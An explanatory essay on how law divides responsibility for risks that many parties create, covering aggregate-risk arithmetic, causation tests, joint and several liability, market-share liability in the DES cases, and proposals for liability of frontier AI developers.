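# Legal tools for dividing responsibility for a risk that many parties create

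## How do many acceptable risks add up to an unacceptable one?

When several factories discharge into one river, or several manufacturers sell the same dangerous drug, the law has to decide which of them are responsible for the resulting harm or risk, and for how much of it. Lawyers use the term *apportionment* for dividing a loss, a risk or a permitted total among the parties that contribute to it. Courts and legislatures have developed several tools for this. Some let the victim collect the whole loss from any one wrongdoer, some divide the loss by market share, and others limit the total before anyone is hurt. Apportionment is difficult because each party's contribution can look small or be impossible to trace, even when the total is large.

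The arithmetic is short. Suppose five companies each run a 1% chance per year of causing the same catastrophe, and suppose the chances are independent, so that an accident at one company makes an accident at another neither more nor less likely. A year passes safely only if all five companies get through it. Each does so with probability 0.99, and all five do with probability 0.99^5, about 95.1%. What remains is the aggregate risk, the total probability of the harm from all the parties together:

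1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

With unequal risks p₁ to pₙ, the formula is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For small risks, the result is close to their sum, here 5%. The sum is slightly too high because it counts a year with two accidents twice.

A regulator that permits any company whose own yearly risk is under 2% would approve five companies that each run an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, and the public would face a total risk of nearly 5% a year. If each company ran a 1.9% risk, the total would be 9.1%. The risk also accumulates over time. Over ten years at 1% a year, one company alone has a 9.6% chance of causing the catastrophe, and the five together have a 39.5% chance. To hold the yearly total to 2%, the regulator would have to limit each of five equal companies to about 0.4%, or each of ten to about 0.2%, so the risk a company may run would depend on how many others there are.

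A company can also defend itself by pointing to its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds given what the others are doing. Four companies together create a 3.9% risk, so the fifth adds just under one percentage point. Any company with rivals, including an AI company, can make this argument, and all five can make it at once.

The total risk depends on how the companies' accidents are related, but if each company's own risk is 1%, the total must lie between 1% and 5%. It would be 1% if all five companies relied on the same flawed component and could only fail together, and exactly 5% if their accidents could never coincide.

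### Risk before the event, harm after it

In about 19 years out of 20, the five companies hurt nobody, so there is ordinarily nothing to sue over, even though the risk exists. It therefore helps to distinguish two kinds of legal control, liability and regulation. Under liability, a court orders whoever is responsible for a harm to pay after someone has suffered it, though the prospect of paying damages also gives a company a reason to be careful beforehand. Under regulation, an authority sets conditions on the activity in advance and can fine a company that breaks them even if no accident follows.

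In theory, liability handles the five companies better than the 2% rule does, because it counts every company's share of the risk, however small. If each company knew that it would pay in full for any catastrophe it caused, it would expect to pay an average of 1% of the loss per year, and the five together would expect to pay about 5%. But this works only if the victims can find the company responsible and that company can pay.

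Those two conditions are among the four that the economist Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, used to explain when liability works better and when regulation does. The other two are whether the authority or the parties know more about the risk, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident, while significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) followed with a formal model in which the regulator knows too little and the threat of a lawsuit is too weak. In that model, using both together is generally better than relying on either alone.

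A company that causes a catastrophe may be unable to pay for the harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) makes this point about frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, cannot give a company a financial reason to avoid harms so large that the damages would exceed everything it owns. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think full liability would be unfair. If forced to choose, van der Merwe and colleagues would probably favour regulation, with tort law filling gaps until it arrives and supporting it afterwards.

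### But-for cause and its two repairs

Even when harm has happened and the defendants are rich, a claimant has to connect the harm to each defendant. The usual test is but-for cause, under which an act causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Seth Doull & another vs. Anna C. Foster & another* (2021) is an ordinary example. A nurse practitioner failed to diagnose the blood clots in a patient's lungs, and the patient later died of complications. The jury found the failure negligent, but the nurse practitioner owed nothing because the jury also found that the failure had not caused the death. It apparently believed a defense expert who said that an earlier diagnosis would have changed nothing.

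A harm can have any number of but-for causes, so if two careless acts were both necessary, both count. The test works badly when a harm had more causes than it needed. The Massachusetts court illustrated this with an example from a standard summary of American tort law. Two campers each leave a campfire burning, and the fires spread, merge and destroy a hunting lodge that either would have destroyed alone. Each camper can truthfully say that the lodge would have burned anyway, so under a strict but-for test neither caused the loss, and the owner collects from nobody. A camper who expects the neighbor to leave a fire burning also has no legal reason to put out their own.

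The US Supreme Court faced a version of this problem in a criminal case, *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Marcus Burrage had sold heroin to a man who died after taking it with oxycodone and other drugs. Experts agreed that the heroin contributed to the death, but could not say that the man would have lived without it. Prosecutors argued that it was enough for the heroin to contribute to the mixed-drug intoxication, which was itself a but-for cause of death. The court rejected this argument. It read "results from" in the drug statute to require that the heroin itself be a but-for cause, and threw out the 20-year minimum sentence that depended on the death. It left open whether the same rule applies when a drug would have been enough to kill by itself.

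In the court's baseball analogy, a home run causes a 1–0 win, but nobody would say that an early home run caused a 5–2 win. By this reasoning, if the five runs came in one at a time, none of them caused the win, because the team would still have won with one run fewer.

Courts and scholars have tried two repairs. The older one is the "substantial factor" test. Under this test, a court asks whether the defendant's act was a substantial factor in producing the harm, as each campfire plainly was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls the test circular and vague, and argues that it gets the fires right mainly by relying on the judge's intuition. In 2021 the Massachusetts court reached a similar view. It found that "substantial" could be too demanding, because it could exclude an act that was necessary but minor, and also too lenient, because it could invite jurors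 to punish serious carelessness that had made no difference. The court dropped the test for most negligence cases but kept it, for now, in cases about asbestos and other toxic substances, where a victim often cannot show which exposures were necessary. Two of the five judges would have kept it in more cases because they feared that people with good claims would lose without it.

The newer fix is the "necessary element of a sufficient set" (NESS) test. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, Richard Wright proposed it in 1985, building on work by Hart and Honoré and by Mackie. An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm but would not have been sufficient without that act, even if another set was also sufficient. The first campfire, the dry forest and the wind were together enough to burn the lodge, but the forest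 and wind alone were not, so the first fire is a cause. The second fire is a cause for the same reason.

*Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation* (Weigand, 2019) objects to the spread of "substantial factor" and the related idea of "causal sets" in the latest summary of American tort law, because they could impose liability for conduct that was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. Weigand later argued the Massachusetts case for the defendants. He is right about the consequence, but whether it is a defect depends on the pattern of the harm.

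### Five patterns

The simplest pattern is separable harm. If one driver dents the door of a parked car and another breaks its windscreen an hour later, a court can work out the cost of each repair and order each driver to pay for the damage they caused.

In other cases several acts combine into one harm. The UK Supreme Court's *FCA v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021) discusses a factory that burned down because an employee left untested equipment running overnight and the equipment was defective. Neither would have started the fire without the other. Both causes satisfy the but-for test, but the test gives no way to split the loss, because no separate part of the fire came from the defect. Where people are at fault for acts that combine like this, the law commonly holds each of them liable for the whole loss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes.

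Sometimes only one member of a group caused the harm, and nobody knows which. Suppose two hunters fire toward a hiker, one bullet hits, and nobody can prove whose it was. A civil claimant normally has to prove that a defendant more likely than not caused the injury, but the probability for each hunter is only 50%. Neither repair helps here, because the bullet that missed was not a cause under any theory, and the hiker lacks evidence of who fired the one that hit.

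Some harm arises only above a threshold. The UK Supreme Court gives the example of 20 people who push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. The bus would have fallen without any one of them, so no single push was necessary, and none was sufficient. Conduct of exactly this kind worries Weigand, yet a test that clears all 20 people treats nobody as a cause of the wreck. Under NESS, each person counts as a cause because each is a necessary member of some sufficient group of 13. Pollution can work the same way, when a river can absorb each factory's waste but not the waste of all of them together. For chemicals, regulators track the combined risk with a running sum called the hazard index.

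The court used the bus example to decide who would pay for pandemic losses. Insurers had agreed to cover business interruption following cases of a notifiable disease near the premises, often within 25 miles. They argued that the government would have imposed national restrictions even without the cases near any particular shop, which was probably true of every shop in the country. The court held that all the cases of Covid-19 were equal causes of the restrictions, although no single case was necessary or sufficient.

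How far this goes is uncertain. Some scholars would not count a teaspoon of water added to a flooding river as a cause of the flood. Wright replied that if a million people had each added a teaspoon, the flood would then have no cause. Wright would call each teaspoon a cause but excuse whoever poured it from liability. The court did not accept that causation is purely a question of fact, and said that the answer depends on the context. It was interpreting an insurance contract, where fault is irrelevant, so the ruling does not settle what happens when a victim sues a wrongdoer. The Massachusetts court would also let a jury excuse a trivial contributor. That is sensible when another contributor is large, but when all of them are trivial, the jury could excuse everyone who contributed to the harm.

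The last pattern is risks that raise one another. Two drivers racing on a public road each go faster because the other does. Van der Merwe and colleagues see a similar danger among AI developers, where one company's irresponsible practices could weaken its competitors' incentives to be careful. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a sixth company joins the original five with a risk of 1%, and the added competition pushes each of the five from 1% to 1.5%. All six would still pass the 2% rule, but the total risk would rise from 4.9% to 8.2%. The newcomer's arrival would have added 3.3 percentage points, while an inspector who looked only at its own operations would find a risk of 1%.

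### Why tests of individual fault can clear everyone

Causation is only part of most claims. A court usually also asks whether each defendant, considered separately, was at fault. In civil negligence the standard is reasonable care, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a company's failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence against it. If all five companies run the same 1% risk in the same way, none of them departs from the industry standard.

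Criminal law has the same structure. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template that many US states have drawn on, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" that harm will result from "his conduct". Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. Criminal negligence concerns the same kind of risk, but the person should have been aware of it and was not. Each of the five companies can answer that the risk from its conduct is 1%. No single company's conduct creates the combined 4.9% risk.

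A prosecutor can reply that, under the Code, the circumstances known to the defendant also matter. This helps when the contributions interact, because someone who joins a dozen people already pushing a bus knows what one more push may do. It helps much less when the risks are independent, because knowing about the other four companies does not change the danger from the defendant's own.

Whether a risk is "unjustifiable" depends partly on the benefits of the conduct. Judging parties one by one is defensible if the benefits add up just as the risks do, because if each company's activity is worth its risk, the total is too. This reasoning fails when the benefits overlap. If five companies race to sell much the same product, their risks add up, but together they provide less than five times the benefit of one.

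The meaning of "substantial" is also flexible. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a recklessness provision based on the Model Penal Code, says that the forbidden risks cannot be precisely defined. Guidance from the Australian Attorney-General's Department reports a view that, for conduct with no redeeming social value, any risk above a bare logical possibility is substantial, though other writers are more cautious. A court could well decide that a 1% chance of a catastrophe is substantial on its own, and hold all five companies at fault without adding their risks together. That argument is weaker when more companies each create a smaller risk. For example, 500 companies that each run a 0.01% risk produce the same combined risk of 4.9%.

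## Who pays when several parties cause one harm together?

When a court finds two or more parties responsible for the same harm, it must also decide how much each pays. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole loss from any one of them. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. If every party can pay, each usually ends up paying the same amount under either rule. If one party is bankrupt, has disappeared or has legal immunity, the victim bears that party's share under several liability, while the other parties bear it under joint and several liability.

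### From the victim's claim to the final bill

People who act in concert are jointly liable even if only one of them did the damage. When two drivers agree to race on a public road and one hits a pedestrian, the other is generally liable too. Parties who acted separately are jointly liable if they caused an indivisible harm, meaning a single injury that a court cannot split into parts, such as a death.

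In a typical American case about an indivisible harm, the victim first proves that each defendant was at fault and caused the harm. The jury then divides the fault into percentages, including any fault of the victim's, and the judge usually deducts the victim's percentage from the award. The victim may collect the rest from any liable defendant or combination of defendants, but never more than the total. A defendant who has paid more than its share can then sue the others to recover the excess, which is called contribution.

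Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who study how jurors assign blame for harm involving AI, give an extreme example. A victim with a $100,000 loss is 1% at fault, a rich defendant is also 1% at fault, and a poor defendant is 98% at fault. The victim may collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. That defendant can then claim $98,000 from the poor one, but can recover only what the poor defendant is able to pay.

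The fault percentages compare how badly the parties behaved. They do not measure how much of the injury each party caused, because an indivisible harm, such as a death in a car crash, has no separate portions that can be traced to each party.

### An example with one insolvent party

Suppose three companies together cause a $100 billion loss. Company A has 60% of the fault, B has 30% and C has 10%, and the victims have none. B and C can pay whatever they owe, but A can pay only $20 billion.

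Under several liability, the victims collect $20 billion from A, $30 billion from B and $10 billion from C, and bear the remaining $40 billion themselves. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the full $100 billion, and B and C have to divide A's $40 billion shortfall between them. If B and C divide it in proportion to their fault, which is three to one, B pays another $30 billion, for a total of $60 billion, and C pays another $10 billion, for a total of $20 billion.

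Without a rule for dividing the shortfall, the outcome could depend on whom the victims sued. They might collect everything from C. If C could then recover only $20 billion from A and B's original $30 billion share from B, C would bear $50 billion, five times its own share. American courts and legislatures have mostly divided such shortfalls by fault, according to Nguyen and colleagues. In a 1983 California case, the two solvent parties had 10% and 40% of the fault. The court made them bear 20% and 80% of the loss, rejecting an equal split of the missing half, which would have produced 35% and 65%.

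American states disagree about which rule is best, so the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 2000, describes five. The first two are pure joint liability and pure several liability. The third is joint liability with the shortfall reallocated by fault, as in the example. The fourth makes a party jointly liable only if its fault reaches a threshold, often 50% or 51%. The fifth applies joint liability to economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages, and several liability to losses such as pain and suffering.

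The threshold matters a great deal in the example (all figures are in billions of dollars):

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Joint liability, shortfall reallocated by fault | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Joint liability only at 51% of the fault or more | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Joint liability only at 25% of the fault or more | 20 | 70 | 10 | 100 |

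The victims recover nothing extra under a 51% threshold here, because the only company above it has no money. The threshold helps victims when the main wrongdoer is rich and the minor ones are poor, which is also when joint liability is easiest to defend.

Under any of these rules, victims can recover no more than the liable parties have. If B and C also had only $20 billion each, the victims would receive $50 billion under several liability and $60 billion under joint liability. One proposal for AI, shared residual liability, would have other companies in the industry cover the shortfall.

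### Dividing the pollution at Arvin

Defendants can escape joint liability by showing that a harm is divisible. The evidence can be rough, as it was in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009). The case arose under the Superfund law of 1980, which makes owners and operators of polluted sites, among others, pay for cleanup whether or not they were careless. Under this law, a defendant who wants to pay only a share must prove that there is a reasonable basis for calculating it.

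Brown & Bryant, a distributor of farm chemicals, began operating on 3.8 acres in Arvin, California, in 1960. In 1975 it expanded onto 0.9 acres leased from two railroads. It spilled chemicals throughout its 28 years of operation, and they seeped into the groundwater. By 1989 the company was insolvent, and by 1998 the federal and California governments had spent more than $8 million on the site. They sued the railroads, as owners of part of the land, and Shell, which had supplied some of the chemicals.

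The trial judge worked out the railroads' share from three numbers. Their parcel made up 19% of the site, and Brown & Bryant had leased it for 45% of the time it was in business. Two chemicals had caused the contamination from that parcel that needed cleaning up, and the judge held those two responsible for about two-thirds of the contamination at the whole site. The calculation was:

0.19 × 0.45 × 0.66 ≈ 6%

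The judge then allowed for an error of up to 50% and raised the share to 9%. An appeals court agreed that the harm was divisible in theory but thought the data were too poor to divide it, so it held the railroads and Shell jointly liable for the entire cost.

The U.S. Supreme Court restored the 9%. It conceded that the evidence for the two-thirds figure was weak but found the weakness harmless. Without that figure and the allowance for error, multiplying the shares for area and time (0.19 × 0.45) still gives about 9%.

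Multiplying area by time assumes that contamination was spread evenly across every acre and every year, which is rarely true. The result was reasonable in this case because the judge had also found that releases on Brown & Bryant's own land were at least ten times as large as those on the railroads' parcel. That would put the railroads' share at no more than one-eleventh, or about 9%.

The decision left the governments with most of the bill. The justices cleared Shell because knowing that a customer spills a product is not the same as arranging for its disposal. Brown & Bryant was insolvent, so nobody else in the case could pay the remaining 91%. Under the ruling, whether a harm is divisible depends on evidence about who contributed what, not on fairness. Fairness matters later, when jointly liable parties sue each other for contribution.

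The Superfund law now covers more pollution than it did then. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added PFOA and PFOS, two of the long-lasting industrial chemicals called PFAS, to the list of hazardous substances. A federal appeals court upheld that decision on August 18, 2026. The law firm Pillsbury's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s CERCLA Hazardous-Substance Designations for PFAS* points out that liability can now reach "passive receivers", such as water utilities and landfills that never made the chemicals but received them from others. The EPA generally does not intend to pursue many of these organizations, but that policy is not binding and does not stop a manufacturer from suing them for contribution.

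### Does joint liability make anyone more careful?

If every party can pay, the choice between the two rules may hardly affect how careful they are. Suppose two companies can each take a precaution costing $1.5 million. A $100 million accident has a 5% chance of happening if neither company takes it, 3% if one does and 1% if both do. Each precaution prevents $2 million of expected loss, so both are worth taking.

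Under a negligence rule, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing. A careless company whose rival is careful bears the whole 3% risk, an expected cost of $3 million. If both are careless and split the damages, each expects to pay $2.5 million. Being careful is cheaper in either case. William Landes and Richard Posner, two founders of the economic analysis of law, made this general argument in 1980. They also defended the old common-law rule that a defendant who had paid all the damages could not seek contribution from the others, arguing that contribution suits cost money and would not make anyone more careful.

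Strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful, can give companies too little reason to take precautions. If the two companies split every loss equally, a $1.5 million precaution that prevents $2 million in losses saves the company that takes it only $1 million, so neither company takes it. Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz analyzed this weakness in 1989. Basing each company's share on its contribution to the harm can reduce the problem, because taking care then reduces a company's share of the loss as well as the risk.

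Suppose the $100 billion accident caused by companies A, B and C has a 1% chance of happening each year. Because A would be insolvent, it expects to pay $200 million a year instead of the $600 million that matches its fault, whether liability is joint or several. Joint liability raises B's expected payment from $300 million to $600 million, and C's from $100 million to $200 million. If B could halve the risk by spending $200 million a year to inspect A's work, the inspection would reduce B's expected payments by $300 million a year under joint liability but only $150 million under several liability, so B would pay for it only under joint liability.

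This works only if B has some power over A. A company can often inspect its supplier, buy from someone else, or demand that the supplier carry insurance. If it can do none of these, joint liability merely raises its costs. It could also bankrupt a company that could have paid its own share, and that company would then have as little reason as A to worry about larger losses. Kornhauser and Revesz concluded in 1990 that neither rule is always better when some parties may be insolvent.

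### Little fault and deep pockets

Critics of joint liability usually complain that it makes people pay for what others did. C has 10% of the fault but pays 20% of the loss because A cannot pay. A defendant with 1% of the fault could in principle have to pay for almost everything, so lawyers have a reason to look for a defendant with money.

The best reply is that someone has to bear A's $40 billion, either B and C, who helped cause the harm, or the victims, who in this example did nothing wrong. If C's conduct was a but-for cause of the loss, C cannot really complain that it is paying for harm it did not cause.

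This reply is much weaker if the victim was also careless, because then there is no innocent party to protect. Some courts make such a victim share the shortfall. In another California case from 1983, a driver who was 20% at fault sued a defendant who was 10% at fault, and the driver had to absorb two-thirds of an insolvent party's share. The reply is also weak where liability does not depend on fault, since a water utility that received PFAS from a factory upstream may not have been careless. It is weak too where no single contribution was necessary, as with the 20 people pushing the bus, because C's conduct was not a but-for cause. On balance, reallocation by fault seems the best of the American versions when the victims are innocent, because they recover in full and the solvent parties share the burden predictably.

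### Several companies in one AI supply chain

An AI system usually involves several parties. One company trains a model, another builds a product on it, and a user tells that product what to do. Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that courts can use existing law to trace responsibility through these stages, but lists how to divide it among the parties as one of four remaining gaps.

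The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and allows companies that are liable for the same damage to be held jointly and severally liable. Suppose that a company builds a medical app on another company's model and a defect in the model injures a patient. The patient can collect full compensation from either company without proving that anyone was careless. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. Neither company owes the patient less because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the injury.

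An exception for small software firms lets a manufacturer that builds such a firm's component into its product agree by contract to give up its right to recover from that firm. The manufacturer still owes the patient the full amount.

The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026, and member states must pass national laws to implement it by December 9. Some will be late; on December 4, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. The directive would also leave some losses from a catastrophe uncompensated. It compensates individuals for injury, property damage and lost data, but excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. A business that lost revenue when an AI system disabled the power grid could not claim under it.

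The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading center-right member answered that the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

A stricter proposal in the United States is *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. It would make frontier AI developers strictly liable when their models cause catastrophic harm. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, either in one event or over any 12 months. It covers general-purpose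 models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. All the frontier developers in one chain of development would be jointly and severally liable, and would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm.

Companies that only deploy the models would be exempt from this new liability, though victims could still sue them for negligence. The bill would also cancel contracts that require others to cover a frontier developer's losses. Nguyen and colleagues are less concerned about such contracts because they expect that a model's developer and the company deploying it can negotiate who bears which risk. That is plausible for two large companies, but less so for a startup that depends on one of a few developers and cannot inspect the model, the situation that worries the Future of Life Institute.

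Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers a rule based on fault. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) mainly proposes regulation but also discusses liability. Amodei wants AI companies to be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault". He also says that complying with AI legislation should not protect them from liability, and that liability alone would not ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the liability passage in full in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points.

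Amodei's position clearly conflicts with strict liability, but it may not conflict with joint liability. "Apportioned based on fault" could mean that each company pays only its own percentage, or that the victim collects the full amount and the companies then divide it among themselves by fault. The two readings differ by $40 billion in the example of A, B and C, and Anthropic could well be one of the companies able to pay. A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 will use relative fault to divide responsibility between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions.

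### What jurors do with the AI's share of the blame

Under any American rule based on fault, jurors set the percentages, and some of them blame the AI itself. An AI system cannot be a defendant or pay damages, so its share has to go to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues tested where it goes in an online experiment with 199 mock jurors in the United States. Each participant judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

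Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI system. About 36% gave the AI some of the blame in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three.

One participant initially assigned 10% of the fault for the manuscript leak to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Adding the AI's share to the company's would have given the company 55%. Instead, the participant raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%. Suppose the loss was $100,000 and the user had no money. Under several liability, the victim would receive $30,000 instead of $55,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim would receive $75,000 instead of $90,000.

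In 71 (73%) of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, participants moved at least part of its share to the victim, the user or both. Some of them had only scaled up everyone's percentage to fill the gap. After the researchers allowed for this, blame still shifted to the victim or user in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the company ought to answer for everything its AI does. Employers generally answer for an employee's entire share, and Nguyen and colleagues discuss this comparison without fully committing to it.

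The last stage tested a common worry about joint liability, that jurors will invent a little fault in a rich defendant so that the victim gets paid. Participants learned how the law would treat their fault percentages, and a calculator showed them the resulting payments. Some learned a threshold rule, such as joint and several liability, under which any fault at all can make the company liable for everything. Only 10 of 258 verdicts in these groups crossed their rule's threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Across the four threshold rules, the share of verdicts on the side of the threshold that favored the victim rose by an estimated 3.9 percentage points.

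For joint and several liability alone, the estimate was 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to 7.5. The small estimate is mildly reassuring, but the interval includes noticeable effects. The researchers also did not tell participants who could afford to pay, so a juror who suspects that the user cannot pay might behave differently.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators should apply joint and several liability when companies and users have both been careless with generative AI. They point out that Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability for negligence, already make exceptions for some kinds of pollution. Their proposal would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim, because the judge deducts the victim's share before anyone pays.

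### Why rival developers are different

Companies in one supply chain can easily contribute to the same event, but rival developers usually do not. Each of the five companies runs an independent 1% yearly risk of a catastrophe. If one company's model causes a $100 billion loss, the victims have no claim against the other four under any version of joint liability, because those companies ran the same risk but their models had no part in the accident. If the responsible company has $20 billion, that is all the victims receive. Each company therefore expects to pay $200 million a year for a risk that costs the public $1 billion, and joint liability does not reduce that gap.

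An exception could arise if an attacker used one developer's model to find a weakness in a power grid and a rival's model to write the code that exploited it, causing a blackout. If the attack needed both models, each was a but-for cause of the blackout, and the two developers could be jointly liable, provided that each was at fault or had sold a defective product. Developers who agreed to skip a safety test could also be liable for acting in concert.

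Joint liability is harder to apply to ordinary competition. Two drivers who agree to race are responsible for each other's driving, but a developer that cuts its testing short because a rival is about to release a model has made no agreement with that rival. The rival will normally not be jointly liable for an accident, even if it made the accident more likely.

Investigators may also know that one of several models caused a disaster but, as with the two hunters, be unable to tell which one. Joint liability ordinarily doesn't help the victims in that situation. The California Supreme Court faced the same difficulty with a prescription drug in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*.

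## What if no one can tell whose product did the harm?

In *Sindell*, the California Supreme Court built its answer on its decision in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), a case about a hunting accident. Charles Summers, Harold Tice and a man named Simonson went out to shoot quail in November 1945. Summers walked uphill, in plain view of Tice and Simonson. Tice flushed a bird, and both men fired at it in Summers's direction from 75 yards away, using 12-gauge shotguns loaded with the same size of shot. One pellet hit Summers in the right eye and another in the upper lip. The eye injury accounted for most of the damages, and the pellet that caused it must have come from a single gun.

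Summers could show no more than a 50% chance that a given man had hit his eye, which falls just short of the usual civil standard. Both men had fired carelessly and one of them must have caused the injury, so the court shifted the burden of proof, requiring each man to prove that he had not caused it. Neither could, and each was liable for the whole loss. The court reasoned that otherwise both might escape liability and an innocent man would get nothing. It added that defendants are usually better able to explain what happened. Lawyers call this rule alternative liability.

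The argument that defendants have better evidence hardly fits this case, since two men who fire at almost the same moment know no more than the victim about whose shot hit him. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court conceded this and held that the rule does not depend on that argument. The rule is tolerable mainly because both suspects were in court and each was 50% likely to be responsible. With 200 equally likely suspects, the chance for each is 0.5%. If the victim can sue only five of them, there is a 97.5% chance that the one responsible is not in court.

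### The drug with 200 makers

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic drug that mimics the hormone estrogen. British researchers invented it in 1937 and never patented it. In 1947 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed companies to sell it for preventing miscarriages. The FDA banned that use in 1971, after studies linked the drug to cancer and precancerous growths in the daughters of women who had taken it. By one estimate, between 1.5 million and 3 million women took DES while pregnant.

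About 200 companies made the drug to the same formula, and pharmacists often filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock. The cancer took at least 10 or 12 years to appear. By then few families could say whose pills the mother had taken, and the manufacturers had kept no records of individual patients. Judith Sindell sued 11 companies after having a malignant bladder tumor removed. The trial court dismissed her case because she could not identify which company had made the pills her mother took.

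On appeal, the California Supreme Court rejected three existing solutions to the problem, including applying *Summers* unchanged and treating the companies as having acted in concert. It would not apply *Summers* unchanged because only five of the 200 possible makers were before the court. The companies had relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing, but companies in most industries do that, and it does not amount to an agreement to skip safety tests.

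The other theory, industry-wide liability, came from a 1972 federal case about blasting caps. Thirteen children had been hurt in 12 separate explosions, and the six defendants made up nearly the entire American industry. All six left warnings off the individual caps and had delegated some of their safety work to a trade association. The federal judge suggested that such companies jointly controlled the risk. Under that approach, if the children proved that one of the six had made the caps, each company would have to prove that it had not. The judge thought this might be fair for five or ten producers but not for countless small ones. The California court found the theory unsuitable for 200 drug makers that had no shared safety body and whose standards came largely from the FDA.

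The court then created a new rule, market-share liability. The victim must sue companies that together sold a "substantial share" of the DES that her mother might have taken. A company can avoid liability by proving that it could not have made those pills, as one had already done by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born. Every other defendant pays a share of the damages equal to its share of the market. The court did not say how large a "substantial" share must be, though a law review article had suggested 75% to 80%. According to Sindell, Eli Lilly and five or six other companies had made 90% of the DES on the market, which would leave only a 10% chance that the company that made her mother's pills was not among them.

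### Right in total, wrong in most cases

Suppose makers X, Y and Z sold 50%, 30% and 10% of a drug, and defunct companies sold the other 10%. The drug injures 1,000 women, each of whom loses $1 million, and nobody can trace any pill to its maker. If the pills were equally dangerous, X's pills injured about 500 women, Y's about 300 and Z's about 100.

Each woman receives $500,000 from X, $300,000 from Y and $100,000 from Z. Across all 1,000 cases, X pays $500 million, Y pays $300 million and Z pays $100 million, which is about the harm each caused. The vanished companies' $100 million share goes unpaid, so every woman receives $100,000 less, but the 100 women who took those companies' pills are not left with nothing.

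In any single case, though, at most one of the three companies paying the woman made the pills that hurt her. If her mother took Z's pills, $800,000 of her $900,000 comes from companies that had no part in her injury, and the full $900,000 does if the pills came from a company that no longer exists.

The court divided four to three over whether a rule that made each company's total liability roughly right was acceptable if it could be wrong in individual cases. Justice Richardson's dissent objected that a company could have to pay even though it very probably "played no role whatever" in the plaintiff's injury. He also thought the rule unfair to ordinary victims, who get nothing if the person they know injured them is bankrupt, while a DES plaintiff could choose among rich companies. He warned that the rule would discourage drug development, and he would have left the problem to the legislature.

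Richardson was right about the individual case, and the majority never really denied it. The majority argued instead that no company would pay much more than the cost of the injuries from its own pills. That seems a good answer for a drug with thousands of victims, because otherwise every maker would have kept money that the makers as a group certainly owed. But the answer depends on accurate market figures, and the majority left the problem of finding them to later trials.

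### How later courts changed the rule

Five years later, Christine Murphy tried to use the rule against a single company, Squibb, which she said was the second-largest seller of DES, with 10% of the national market. In *Murphy v. E. R. Squibb & Sons, Inc.* (1985), the California Supreme Court rejected her attempt, holding that 10% was not a substantial share because there was a 90% chance another company had made the pills.

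In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court then held that each company owes only its own share, even when the victim cannot sue the others. The plaintiffs had wanted joint and several liability, or at least to have each defendant's share scaled up until the shares added up to 100%, but the court refused both. This largely answered Richardson's complaint about bankrupt wrongdoers, since a DES plaintiff now also loses whatever the missing companies would have paid.

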